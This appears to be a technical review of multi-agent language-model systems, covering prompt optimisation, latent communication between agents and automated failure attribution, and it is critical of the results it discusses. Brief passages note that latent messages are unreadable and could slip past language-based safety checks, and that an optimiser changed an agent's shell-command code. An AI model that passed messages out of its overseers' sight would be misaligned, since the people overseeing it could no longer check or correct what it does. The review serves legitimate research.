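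This works only if local rewards agree with the system's score. Wu and colleagues call a local reward aligned if, for any input, an output with a higher local reward leads to an expected final result at least as good. This condition is not quite enough, because a prompt affects many inputs. Suppose a new prompt raises the local reward by 3 on one question and lowers it by 1 on another, while the chance of success rises by 0.1 on the first and falls by 0.5 on the second. The local reward ranks the outputs correctly on both questions, but its average rises while the average chance of success falls. Wu and colleagues overlook this case in part of their proof. A local reward proportional to the expected final result would avoid the problem, and the validation check catches some of the errors.

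Even with perfect local rewards, the method has been proved only to reach a point where no component can improve alone. In the convention game, two agents still using the old convention are already at such a point.

The trained local rewards picked the better of two outputs 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% to 91% across the five test systems. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. This is a reason for caution about methods that ask a language model to judge intermediate steps, although TextGrad and GEPA also show the model the final result.

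The table gives the main results. Amazon and PubMedQA are scored by accuracy, STaRK-Prime by a ranking metric, HotpotQA by word overlap with the correct answer, and BigCodeBench by the share of programs that pass their tests.

| System and task | What Optimas could change | Test examples | Unoptimised | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: predict a shopper's next item | Weights of two small models, one prompt | 99 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
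| PubMedQA: answer medical questions | Two choices of model, two prompts | 500 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| STaRK-Prime: search biomedical records | Two prompts, two numerical weights | 96 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA: answer from several documents | Four prompts, number of documents | 100 | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| BigCodeBench: write and test programs | Three prompts | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

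Optimas was the only method to improve all five systems. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but on Amazon and BigCodeBench they did not compare it with the highest-scoring alternative. Using the highest-scoring alternative for every system reduces the average relative improvement to 10.6%, or 4.1 percentage points. On Amazon, Optimas beat REINFORCE, the best alternative, by about two shoppers. On PubMedQA, a method that only chose between models reached 67.9, so changing the prompts probably added little there.

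The comparison with DSPy is also incomplete, because Wu and colleagues switched off DSPy's search for demonstrations so that they could compare instructions alone. The gain on HotpotQA seems sensitive to the set-up. In a further test that varied the number of candidate prompts, the scores ranged from 19 to 30, all below the unoptimised system's score in the main comparison.

Local rewards reduce the need for full runs but don't remove it. Optimas used the equivalent of 710 full runs per system on average, compared with 800 for TextGrad and 790 for DSPy. On Amazon, Wu and colleagues count 120 runs to train the local rewards, 100 to update them and 93 for validation. The 120 runs are two runs for each of 60 pairs, but each of the system's three components needs its own 60 pairs, so the true total is probably higher.

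### Changing the code and the wiring

If the checker never receives the documents, no prompt can enable it to check whether they support the answer. GPTSwarm, one of the methods in Lee and colleagues' survey, uses reinforcement learning to change the connections between agents. If each possible connection is active with some probability, the score-function estimator can adjust those probabilities using the team's reward, just as it adjusted the planner's choice between two messages. This could add a link from the retriever to the checker.

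GPTSwarm's graphs can't contain loops. ADAS and AFlow represent the system as Python code, and a language model proposes changes based on written feedback. Code can include loops and conditions, so the resulting system could send a rejected answer back to the retriever for a second search.

The number of possible designs grows quickly with the number of agents. If agents act in a fixed order and each can send its output to any later agent, there are 8 possible wirings for three agents and 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, for ten. Testing just 64 designs on 50 tasks each takes 3,200 rollouts. If all 64 have a true success rate of 70% and each is tested on different tasks, the best will still score about 85% by luck. A separate test set is therefore even more important when searching over designs than when searching over a few prompts.

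A fair test of a discovered design also compares it with a simple baseline, in which independent agents vote using the same total number of model calls. Before any prompt optimisation, Bai and Shi's single agent averaged 49.9% over their nine tasks, while four agents that answered independently and voted averaged 58.3%. A chain of agents averaged 58.4%, a team with a coordinator 56.2%, and a team whose members all exchanged messages 59.0%. Most of the benefit came from having four agents rather than from how they were connected.

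One advantage of searching over code is that feedback can be exact. A compiler reports which line failed, whereas a critic of an essay gives an opinion. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write programs for an AMD processor. When the model could refine each program up to ten times without GEPA, the programs used 4.3% of the processor's vector capacity on average. With GEPA, they used 30.5%. GEPA had more attempts and searched on the same tasks it was scored on, but a single prompt from that search, reused for all the tasks with up to ten refinements each, still reached 26.9%.

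GEPA can also edit an agent's code. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), researchers let it revise complete coding agents, and the version it selected for one agent included changes to the code that runs shell commands.

### Prompts compared with weights

For a closed model, changes to text and code are the only option. They are also a good first choice for an open model when rollouts are expensive and the agents mainly lack information about the task, as in GEPA's results on HotpotQA. Prompts optimised for one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, more than TextGrad, Trace or MIPROv2 achieved by optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

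Training the weights works better when the model needs an ability that instructions can't supply, though direct evidence for this is limited. GRPO leads on AIME by only two problems. Chen also tested StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts. Freezing that model's weights changed accuracy on classification tasks by at most 0.4 points and cut the cost to about a third. On three other groups of tasks, training the weights added 1.8 to 4.4 points, although a longer search without training closed the largest gap.

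Long prompts also add tokens to every later call. In Giummarra and colleagues' tests with Qwen, GEPA's mathematics prompt increased the input from about 163 tokens to 1,414 and total token use by 63%, although the model wrote shorter answers. Training can move some of a prompt's benefit into the weights. *P^2O* (2026) alternates between evolving prompts with GEPA and training the model to behave the same way without them. Prompts written by a stronger model scored higher, but less of the improvement carried over into the weights, because these prompts drew out reasoning that the trained model could not yet produce on its own.

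## Can agents be connected so that gradients pass between them?

The methods described so far leave messages as text or discrete actions and work around the missing derivative. An engineer who has the agents' weights can instead let the agents exchange lists of numbers. If the planner sends the solver such a list, backpropagation through the solver gives a derivative for each number, like the −12 in the two-layer network. The final answer can stay as text, because training can use the solver's probability for each token of a known correct answer, which doesn't require sampling any tokens.

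### Small networks with a continuous channel

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet for teams of agents that share a goal. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) describes how it works. A first network turns what an agent observes into a list of numbers, which the agent shares with the others. A second network combines the agent's list with those it receives, and this exchange can repeat. A third converts the result into probabilities for the agent's possible actions. The agent still acts in discrete steps, but backpropagation can carry the error through the messages into the networks that sent them. On a range of cooperative tasks, CommNet outperformed agents that could not communicate.

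Foerster, Assael and colleagues introduced DIAL, short for differentiable inter-agent learning, in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). DIAL's agents send continuous messages in training and single bits in use. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the rule for a message value *m*:

- in training, the receiver gets logistic(*m* + noise)
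- in use, it gets 1 if *m* is above zero and 0 otherwise

The noise prepares the agents for the switch. If its standard deviation is 2, a value of 0.5 turns negative 40% of the time, but a value of 5 only 0.6%. The receiver makes fewer errors when the sender uses values far from zero, which the logistic function already maps to nearly 0 or 1.

The comparison method, RIAL, uses discrete messages throughout and learns from reward alone, so a sender gets no information about how its message affected the receiver's error. DIAL provides that information and can find a useful protocol from fewer samples. It also needs fewer outputs, since it can encode about 1,000 messages in ten bits, while RIAL needs a separate output for each message.

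DIAL needs the gradient path only during training, because a bit can then closely substitute for a number near 0 or 1. English has no such substitute for a language model's internal numbers, so the newer systems keep using the continuous channel after training.

### Hidden states and caches

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers revise this list one after another, and the result at each layer is called a hidden state. Each layer also computes two other lists for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much to draw from each value. If two models have the same weights, one can receive the other's cache and continue as if it had processed the same input itself.

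*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of this latent communication, estimates that a token carries at most about 17 bits, while one hidden state can hold more than 40,000. The second figure measures storage capacity, not how much of the content helps the receiver.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentMAS, which involves no training. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, repeats this for up to 80 steps, and hands its cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. Hidden states differ from the embeddings a model normally reads, so the method multiplies them by a fixed matrix that maps each token's output vector as closely as possible to its input embedding. Zou, Qiu and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% above the baselines and 71% to 84% fewer output tokens. They also prove that the transfer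 is lossless, meaning the next agent computes the same output from the cache as it would from the original inputs, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent can make good use of what it receives.

A communication channel can be trained to suit the models it connects. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) uses trained modules to convert one model's cache and merge it with another's, so that different models can communicate.

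Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained both the receiver and the sender. In their system, Interlat, the sender writes a plan and passes on the last layer's hidden state for each token. The receiver reads these states through a small adapter. The receiver's training rewards correct actions, and also predictions that change when the message comes from a different task, because it could otherwise learn to ignore the message. Training also replaces a random share of the hidden states in each example with the embeddings of the plan's actual words. Without this mixing, success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 33%.

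Du and colleagues then froze the receiver and trained a sender to write shorter messages, with gradients running through the receiver. Freezing a model's weights doesn't block gradients, because the model's output still has a derivative with respect to its input.

The tests used ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 7-billion-parameter receiver completed.

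| Message | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| Plan in text, after fine-tuning | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| Full hidden states | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Eight trained vectors | 66.4 | 60.5 |

The full message took 9.2 seconds to produce, and the eight vectors took 0.2 seconds. In new settings, however, sending the eight vectors worked no better than sending no message. Du and colleagues also trained teams of three small agents jointly, with gradients passing through every message. These teams completed 59% to 61% of tasks in new settings, compared with 52% to 57% for teams using text.

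### DiffMAS and its shared cache

DiffMAS, the method in *Learning to Communicate*, trains a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. All four run on the same frozen language model with different prompts, and training changes only a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. The first three agents each compute a fixed number of latent steps and append the resulting keys and values to a common cache,

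*Z* = [*Z*⁽¹⁾; *Z*⁽²⁾; *Z*⁽³⁾].

No agent overwrites an earlier block. The solver reads the whole cache and writes the answer, and training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = −log *p*_θ(*y*\* | *x*, prompts, *Z*),

where *x* is the question and *y*\* the correct answer.

The case for appending rests on a result about gradient decay. Suppose each of *K* agents instead replaced the previous message *h*ⱼ with a new one of the same size, and each replacement shrank gradients by at least a factor *ρ* below 1. Then

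‖∂*L*/∂*h*ⱼ‖ ≤ *ρ*^(*K*−*j*) ‖∂*L*/∂*h*_K‖.

With four agents and *ρ* = 0.5, the first would receive at most an eighth of the last one's gradient. For the appended cache, the corresponding limit is

‖∂*L*/∂*Z*⁽ʲ⁾‖ ≤ ‖∂*L*/∂*Z*‖,

which doesn't shrink with an agent's distance from the end.

This second inequality is weak, because it holds for any part of any list of numbers. It sets only an upper limit, so it would be true even if the planner's gradient were zero. It also covers only the direct route from a block to the solver. The critic reads the planner's block before writing its own, so the planner also affects the loss through the critic, and gradients on that route can shrink as they do with overwriting. According to the appendix, real systems with overwriting need not shrink gradients, and the solver's attention can weaken them even with an appended cache.

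An experiment gives modest support. Replacing any one agent's latent steps with zeros lowered accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 76.7% to 70.0%, a loss of two problems out of 30.

### Is DiffMAS trained end to end?

The method section describes gradients that pass through every agent. The appendix also describes gradients passing through the latent pathway, so that earlier agents learn what to put in the cache. But according to the caption of the overview diagram, the earlier agents build the cache "without gradient updates" and training updates only the last agent's adapter. It is unclear which procedure produced the results, and the paper links to no code that would show this.

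If gradients stop at the cache, the solver learns to read whatever the other agents write, but the planner gets no training signal about which contents would have helped. The four agents might also share an adapter, in which case training the solver would change the planner's messages too, but not in a direction computed to improve them. One test would be to train the same team with gradients cut at the cache. If accuracy stayed the same, the gradients passing between agents would not be contributing to it.

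The table shows accuracy in percent with Qwen3-8B. The fine-tuned text team trained on the same data with the same settings as DiffMAS.

| Benchmark | Single model | Text team | Fine-tuned text team | LatentMAS | Cache-to-Cache | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 45.5 | 41.4 | 60.1 |
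| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 83.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

The largest gain over the single model was 26.7 points on AIME 2024, which is eight problems, and the fine-tuned text team gained the same number. The mathematics training made one pass through 210 problems with 64 batches per update, so there were at most four updates and little opportunity to learn a new way of communicating. Results also varied erratically with the number of latent steps, from 76.7% at 10 steps to 63.3% at 40 and 73.3% at 100.

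GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence for the latent channel, which beat the fine-tuned text team there by 6.6 points. But its gain of 20.2 points over the single model is unusual, since the gain was only 4.0 to 4.5 points with the four other models tested. Cache-to-Cache's scores of zero are weak evidence against that method, because its modules had been trained on general instruction data, not mathematics.

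### Gradients through several different models

RecursiveMAS has a clearer gradient path. In one of the teams that Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, built, the planner is a Gemma model, the critic a Llama model and the solver a Qwen model. All their weights stay frozen. Training changes only small link modules, which convert one model's hidden state *h* into an input for the next:

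*R*(*h*) = *W*₃*h* + *W*₂*σ*(*W*₁*h*),

where the *W*s are matrices of trainable weights and *σ* is a smooth function. The agents pass hidden states around a loop up to three times, and only the solver writes text, at the end of the last round. The software keeps the entire computation in memory, so the loss on the final answer yields a gradient for the links between agents in every round.

Zou, Pan and colleagues also explain why replacing each token with a smooth mixture of tokens is not enough. When a model is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in its hidden state. With two possible tokens, the slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Two such steps in a row multiply the gradient by about 0.0001. Under their theorem, the link modules keep the gradient close to its original size. The theorem covers the links at the start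 of training, with *W*₃ leaving its input unchanged, but not the language models between them.

RecursiveMAS beat the best alternative on each of six benchmarks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or 8.3% in relative terms. About two thirds of that gain came from two AIME competitions, where the team solved three or four more problems out of 30 in each, with ten attempts per problem. On the other four benchmarks, it led by 2 to 3.4 points. The alternatives included a single model with all its weights fine-tuned on the same training set. RecursiveMAS trained 13 million parameters instead of 4.2 billion and used 15 gigabytes of graphics memory per agent instead of 41.

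### Where the path still ends

These methods require access to the models' internals, which rules out closed models. They also require compatible models or a trained converter. DiffMAS avoids the need for converters by using one model for every role. Ten different models that all exchanged messages directly would need up to 90 converters, one for each direction between each pair, and replacing a model would mean retraining its converters.

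Caches take up far more space than text. Suppose a model has 36 layers, and each key and each value is 1,024 two-byte numbers. One token needs about 147 kilobytes of cache, and a history of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with roughly 40 kilobytes as text. Training takes even more memory, because backpropagation also needs the intermediate values from every agent and every latent step.

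Gradients still cannot pass through tools, such as the web searches in a system by Zou, Pan and colleagues. The system pairs a model that reflects on the problem with one that runs Python code and searches the web. It scored 41.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 39.6% for the tool-using model alone.

An engineer can treat the connected models as a single coagent, using backpropagation inside it and the score-function estimator to estimate the gradient across this remaining gap. The messages between the models then add no sampling noise, unlike the planner's hints in a text-based team.

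### Attempts to read latent messages

Engineers can read a text log, correct a message by hand and pass it to almost any other model. Latent messages allow none of this directly. *Learning to Communicate* describes a LatentMAS failure in which the question was about rectangular boxes inside a sphere, but the last agent began solving a problem about a tetrahedron and ended in repeated, meaningless words. With a text log, an engineer could check whether the tetrahedron first appeared in the planner's message or in the solver's reading of it. Du and colleagues warn that latent messages could also bypass safety checks that work on language.

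Researchers have made only limited attempts to decode the messages that agents send each other. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could interpret some of CommNet's messages, but these came from small networks and simple tasks. Du and colleagues plotted Interlat's messages in two dimensions and found that they cluster by task. The clusters show that a message carries information about its task, but they don't show what plan the message describes.

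They could also test whether a message's content matters without decoding it. When the 7-billion-parameter receiver was given a message from the wrong task, its success rate in familiar settings fell to about 61%, no better than with no message. Results were less consistent for a smaller receiver. Random noise in the message barely changed its success rate in new settings (57.2% compared with 57.5%), but a message from the wrong task lowered it to 47.0%.

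In the most direct attempt, *Language Model Networks* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2025) joined 14 copies of a small language model with trainable connections. The researchers tried to convert the vectors entering the intermediate copies into words, but many words had nearly equal scores, and picking the highest-scoring word each time produced text that was not even English. The vectors leaving those copies were more readable. In one arithmetic problem, a copy near the start produced the correct answer, 18, and all the later copies repeated it.

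This worked because all the copies share weights with the last one, which learned to write English. To decode an intermediate copy, Wu, Wang and Yao removed everything after it and let it write on its own. The resulting sentence is what that copy would have written as the final agent, which may differ from the information that later copies used.

### Several agents or one network?

According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), continuous communication turns a multi-agent system into a single large network. This describes training well, since all the agents are trained on one loss. After training, whether the description still fits depends on whether the agents can work separately.

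DIAL's agents can be connected so that gradients pass between them. Each agent acts on its own observations and sends bits that another program could also produce. RecursiveMAS is an intermediate case. Its models come from different companies and can each still answer questions alone, but they can work together only through links trained for that team.

DiffMAS is closer to one network with several prompts. A single model computes all the latent steps, keeps them in one cache and writes one answer. "Planner" and "critic" are names for instructions given at different points in the computation, and training does not require the planner's block to contain a plan. Wu, Wang and Yao make a similar distinction about their own system, which they regard as a network of language-model modules rather than a full replacement for agents that exchange messages.

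If DiffMAS is one network, a fair baseline is the same model with the same fine-tuning and number of latent steps, but a single prompt. *Learning to Communicate* instead compares it with an untrained single model and a fine-tuned team of agents that communicate in text, so its results don't show whether dividing the work into four roles helps.

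## Can a failure be traced to the agent and step that caused it?

When agents communicate in text, an engineer can read the trace of a failed run and look for the agent and step that caused the failure. This task is called failure attribution. It is slow to do by hand, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models and trained classifiers. On the test set that most of this work uses, the best methods as of late 2026 identify the right agent about two thirds of the time and the exact step a little under half the time.

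### The decisive error

Suppose a planner, a retriever, a solver and a checker receive the question from earlier: how many people live in the town where the painter Vera Holt was born? The correct figure is 8,400. The run goes as follows:

1. The planner asks for the birthplace of "the sculptor Vera Holt" and the population of that town.
2. The retriever finds the painter's biography, which names her birthplace as Aldmere.
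3. The retriever looks up a different town called Aldmere and reports a population of 12,000.
4. The solver answers 12,000.
5. The checker approves the answer.

The planner makes the first mistake, about Holt, who was a painter, but it does no harm. The failure becomes visible in the solver's answer, although the solver only repeated the number it received. Step 3 is the decisive error, which researchers define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Correcting the checker might also have saved the run, if a rejection had led the retriever to search again, but the checker's step comes later.

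Suppose the solver also drops the last digit and answers 1,200. Correcting only the town would change the answer to 840, and correcting only the dropped digit would change it to 12,000. Both answers are still wrong, so no step meets the definition.

Which step counts as decisive can depend on what happens after the correction. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lets the rest of the run follow from the corrected step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the later steps become correct as well. This assumption resolves the case of two errors, since correcting step 3 and everything after it gives 8,400. Taken literally, however, it also makes the planner's harmless slip decisive, because a run that is correct from step 1 onwards succeeds too. The 2025 paper's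 annotators instead looked for the mistake that led to the failure.

### The Who&When test set

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each contributed one run of at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and are up to 130 steps long.

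Three experts divided the failures among themselves and recorded which agent and step caused each one, and why. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled these by discussion, then checked one another's work. Because only one expert first labelled each failure, the study does not measure how often two experts independently chose the same step.

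Because the experts had doubts about the labels, a diagnoser could be marked wrong for a defensible answer. If a fifth of the failures had a second step as defensible as the labelled one, a perfect diagnoser that picked between the two at random would score about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o for the answer:

- *All-at-once:* the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
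- *Step-by-step:* the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- *Binary search:* the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent | Step |
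|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All-at-once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step-by-step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The best results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, therefore come from different methods. All-at-once found the step less often than guessing did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to pick out details in a long text. Step-by-step avoids that problem but judges each step without seeing what followed. In the Holt run, it could easily stop at the word "sculptor".

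Even inaccurate diagnoses can be useful when combined across many failures. For Magentic-One, all three methods, like the experts, attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent.

### Tracers, graphs and tested hypotheses

One later approach trains a model for the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO on 2,500 failures with labelled steps. According to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), AgenTracer's developers obtained these labels by replaying runs with changed steps and by inserting faults at known points, so they didn't need experts to do the labelling.

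A second approach turns the log into a graph of causes. EMFA (Liao et al.) first finds the step where the failure became visible. A language model then records which later steps used information from each earlier step, and EMFA follows these links backwards. In the Holt run, the links lead from the answer of 12,000 to the retriever's second search, and from there to the biography and the plan. The model then goes through the linked steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It would mark the planner's slip as corrected, because the retriever found the right person. EMFA also checks separately for agents that repeat an action without making progress.

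EMFA keeps up to four suspects from these two searches. For each one, the model judges whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. When several corrections would have worked, written rules determine which agent is responsible, for example whether it is the one that wrote a faulty plan or the one that carried it out. When the model chose its suspects without the graph, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the algorithm-generated systems and from 32.8% to 19.0% on the hand-built one.

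EMFA checks its hypotheses only by reasoning about them, so a model that misinterprets the task can confirm its own wrong hypothesis. According to *Dittany* (2026), DoVer forms hypotheses about the cause of a failure, then tests them by making targeted changes and running the system again.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives the model less of the log. It starts from the final result and uses fixed rules to find related steps through handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names or quotations that reappear. The model gets these steps in detail and the rest only in outline. In the Holt run, the figure 12,000 would link the solver's answer to the retriever's second search.

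### Results in late 2026

The table gives step accuracy in percent on Who&When.

| Method and model | Correct answer supplied | Algorithm-generated | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o (2025) | No | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o (2025) | Yes | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| AgenTracer | No | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 54.8 | 29.3 |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4 | 32.8 |
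| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 46.0 | 39.3 |

CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest result on the full set, at 86 of the 184 failures (46.7%). Its lead is narrow, as Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods with the same model and the best of them found 82. CoLFA named the right agent 66.3% of the time.

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and aren't directly comparable with the others. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 failures, together about half of Who&When. The smaller set is from the hand-built system, so one failure there changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. That system's runs also average 29 steps in the test set, compared with 52 in the full set.

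Better models explain only part of the progress since 2025. EMFA, for example, used GPT-4o, the same model as the original study. The prompt's wording and layout also matter a great deal. With the original all-at-once prompt, GLM-5.3-Flash found 9.8% of the steps that caused failures. With CoLFA's instructions and the complete text of every agent's steps, it found 39.1%. Selecting the steps and reorganising their content together added another 7.6 points. A low score for direct prompting may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

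Longer runs remain much harder. LongRCA contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. Without the correct answers, CoLFA named the exact step in 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36.2%. TraceElephant contains 218 failures that arose naturally in three agent systems. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, trained with GSPO on other failures, named the correct step in 38.4% of the TraceElephant failures and the correct agent in 47.0%. The paper's own method, which improves the model and its surrounding program together, named the correct agent more often (70.8%) but the correct step less often (28.9%).

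### Why inserted errors are easier to find

Who&When Pro is far larger, with 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed. This provides causal evidence for each label, which an expert's judgement does not. Inserting the errors also seems to make them easy to recognise.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier that uses no language model. The classifier represents each step by its words, word pairs and short strings of characters, and learns to rank the faulty step above the others in the same run. It found 90.9% of the faulty steps in the text runs of Who&When Pro, and 27.1% when the same method was trained and tested on TraceElephant's natural failures.

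Some of this gap could come from the amount of training data, since Who&When Pro has 6,257 text runs and TraceElephant only 218. But two further tests suggest that the classifier recognises inserted errors by how they look. It still scored 86.8% after Duan and colleagues masked the content words, which removed most of what the agents were discussing. On agent systems absent from its training data, it found 49.0% of the errors, while a rule that always picks the last step found 49.4%.

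*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) likewise reports cues in Who&When Pro that help predict the labels. It also examines AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors. A classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have put one ahead of the other.

On some test sets, a method can also find the error from its position alone. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. Who&When does not have this weakness. Its decisive errors tend to come early, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out, and on its algorithm-generated failures the last-step rule is right less than 1% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter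 for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that a test set where position gives the answer can't show whether attribution methods have any skill.

### What the judging model encodes

A language model that identifies the wrong step might still contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small classifiers, trained on the internal activations of the model that was given the log, not those of the agents that failed.

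They fed the failed runs in Who&When to seven small open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of every step, at two places in every layer, and trained a separate linear probe for each place to distinguish the labelled step from the others. On a new run, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

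Their second method, grafting, changes the model's own answer. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, each of which draws information from selected earlier tokens. The method has three parts:

1. Using labelled runs, the researchers find *locator heads*, whose strongest attention most often falls on the faulty step when the model is about to answer.
2. They find *writer heads*, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives.
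3. On a new run, up to five locator heads vote for a step, and the program adds a signal for that step's number to the writer heads.

Grafting needs labelled runs to choose the locator heads, but it needs no label for the new run. The table shows step accuracy in percent, with the best of three prompting methods for each model.

| Model | Algorithm-generated: prompt | Probe | Graft | Hand-built: prompt | Probe | Graft |
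|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

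On the algorithm-generated systems, average accuracy rises from 18% with the best prompt to 31% with grafting and 43% with probes. On the hand-built system, the corresponding averages are 8%, 21% and 24%. Grafting has higher step accuracy than prompting in all 14 comparisons, but in three of them the best prompt identifies the right agent more often.

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probes and prompts the "knows-but-won't-say gap". The results show that a linear classifier can often recover the responsible step from the activations. The results are weaker evidence that the model had worked out the step and failed to report it, because the probes, unlike the prompted model, learn from labelled failures. Duan and colleagues' classifier also learns from labels, and it found 37.5% of the responsible steps in the algorithm-generated failures using only the text. Much of what the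 probes detect may therefore be patterns in the wording that any trained classifier could learn.

A step's position in the run is a less likely explanation. Zheng and colleagues don't report a probe that uses only position, but Duan and colleagues trained a position-only classifier on the same failures, and it was right only 15.9% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also don't explain how they chose which layer's probe to report. If they chose the one that scored best on the test runs, the reported scores would be inflated.

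Grafting is stronger evidence that the information is in the model's own processing, because the locator heads exist before anyone trains a classifier. But the graft pushes the model towards whatever step those heads voted for. An engineer could read the vote directly, and the study doesn't report how accurate the vote is on its own. These tests also used only small models. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the steps on the algorithm-generated systems when asked directly, more than any probe did.

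### Does correcting the named step help?

A diagnosis is useful if acting on it makes the system succeed, whether or not it matches an expert's label. Canale and Soulis built the ReplayRCA benchmark to measure this with causal replay. A model reads a failed run, names a step *t* and proposes a replacement *a*′ for the original action *a*ₜ. The benchmark restores the exact state before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. Like C3, this method requires a system that engineers can restore completely.

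A second attempt can succeed by luck, so the benchmark also replays the original action as a control, like a placebo in a medical trial. The score is

repair = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ),

where *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *k* is 5. The control matters, because replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time.

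The tests used 62 failures of single agents in a simulated back office, where the agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. Grok 4.7 scored highest among 13 models. The agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok's corrections, compared with 4.5% after the original actions, a gain of 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The lowest-scoring model's corrections raised the success rate by 32.3 points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

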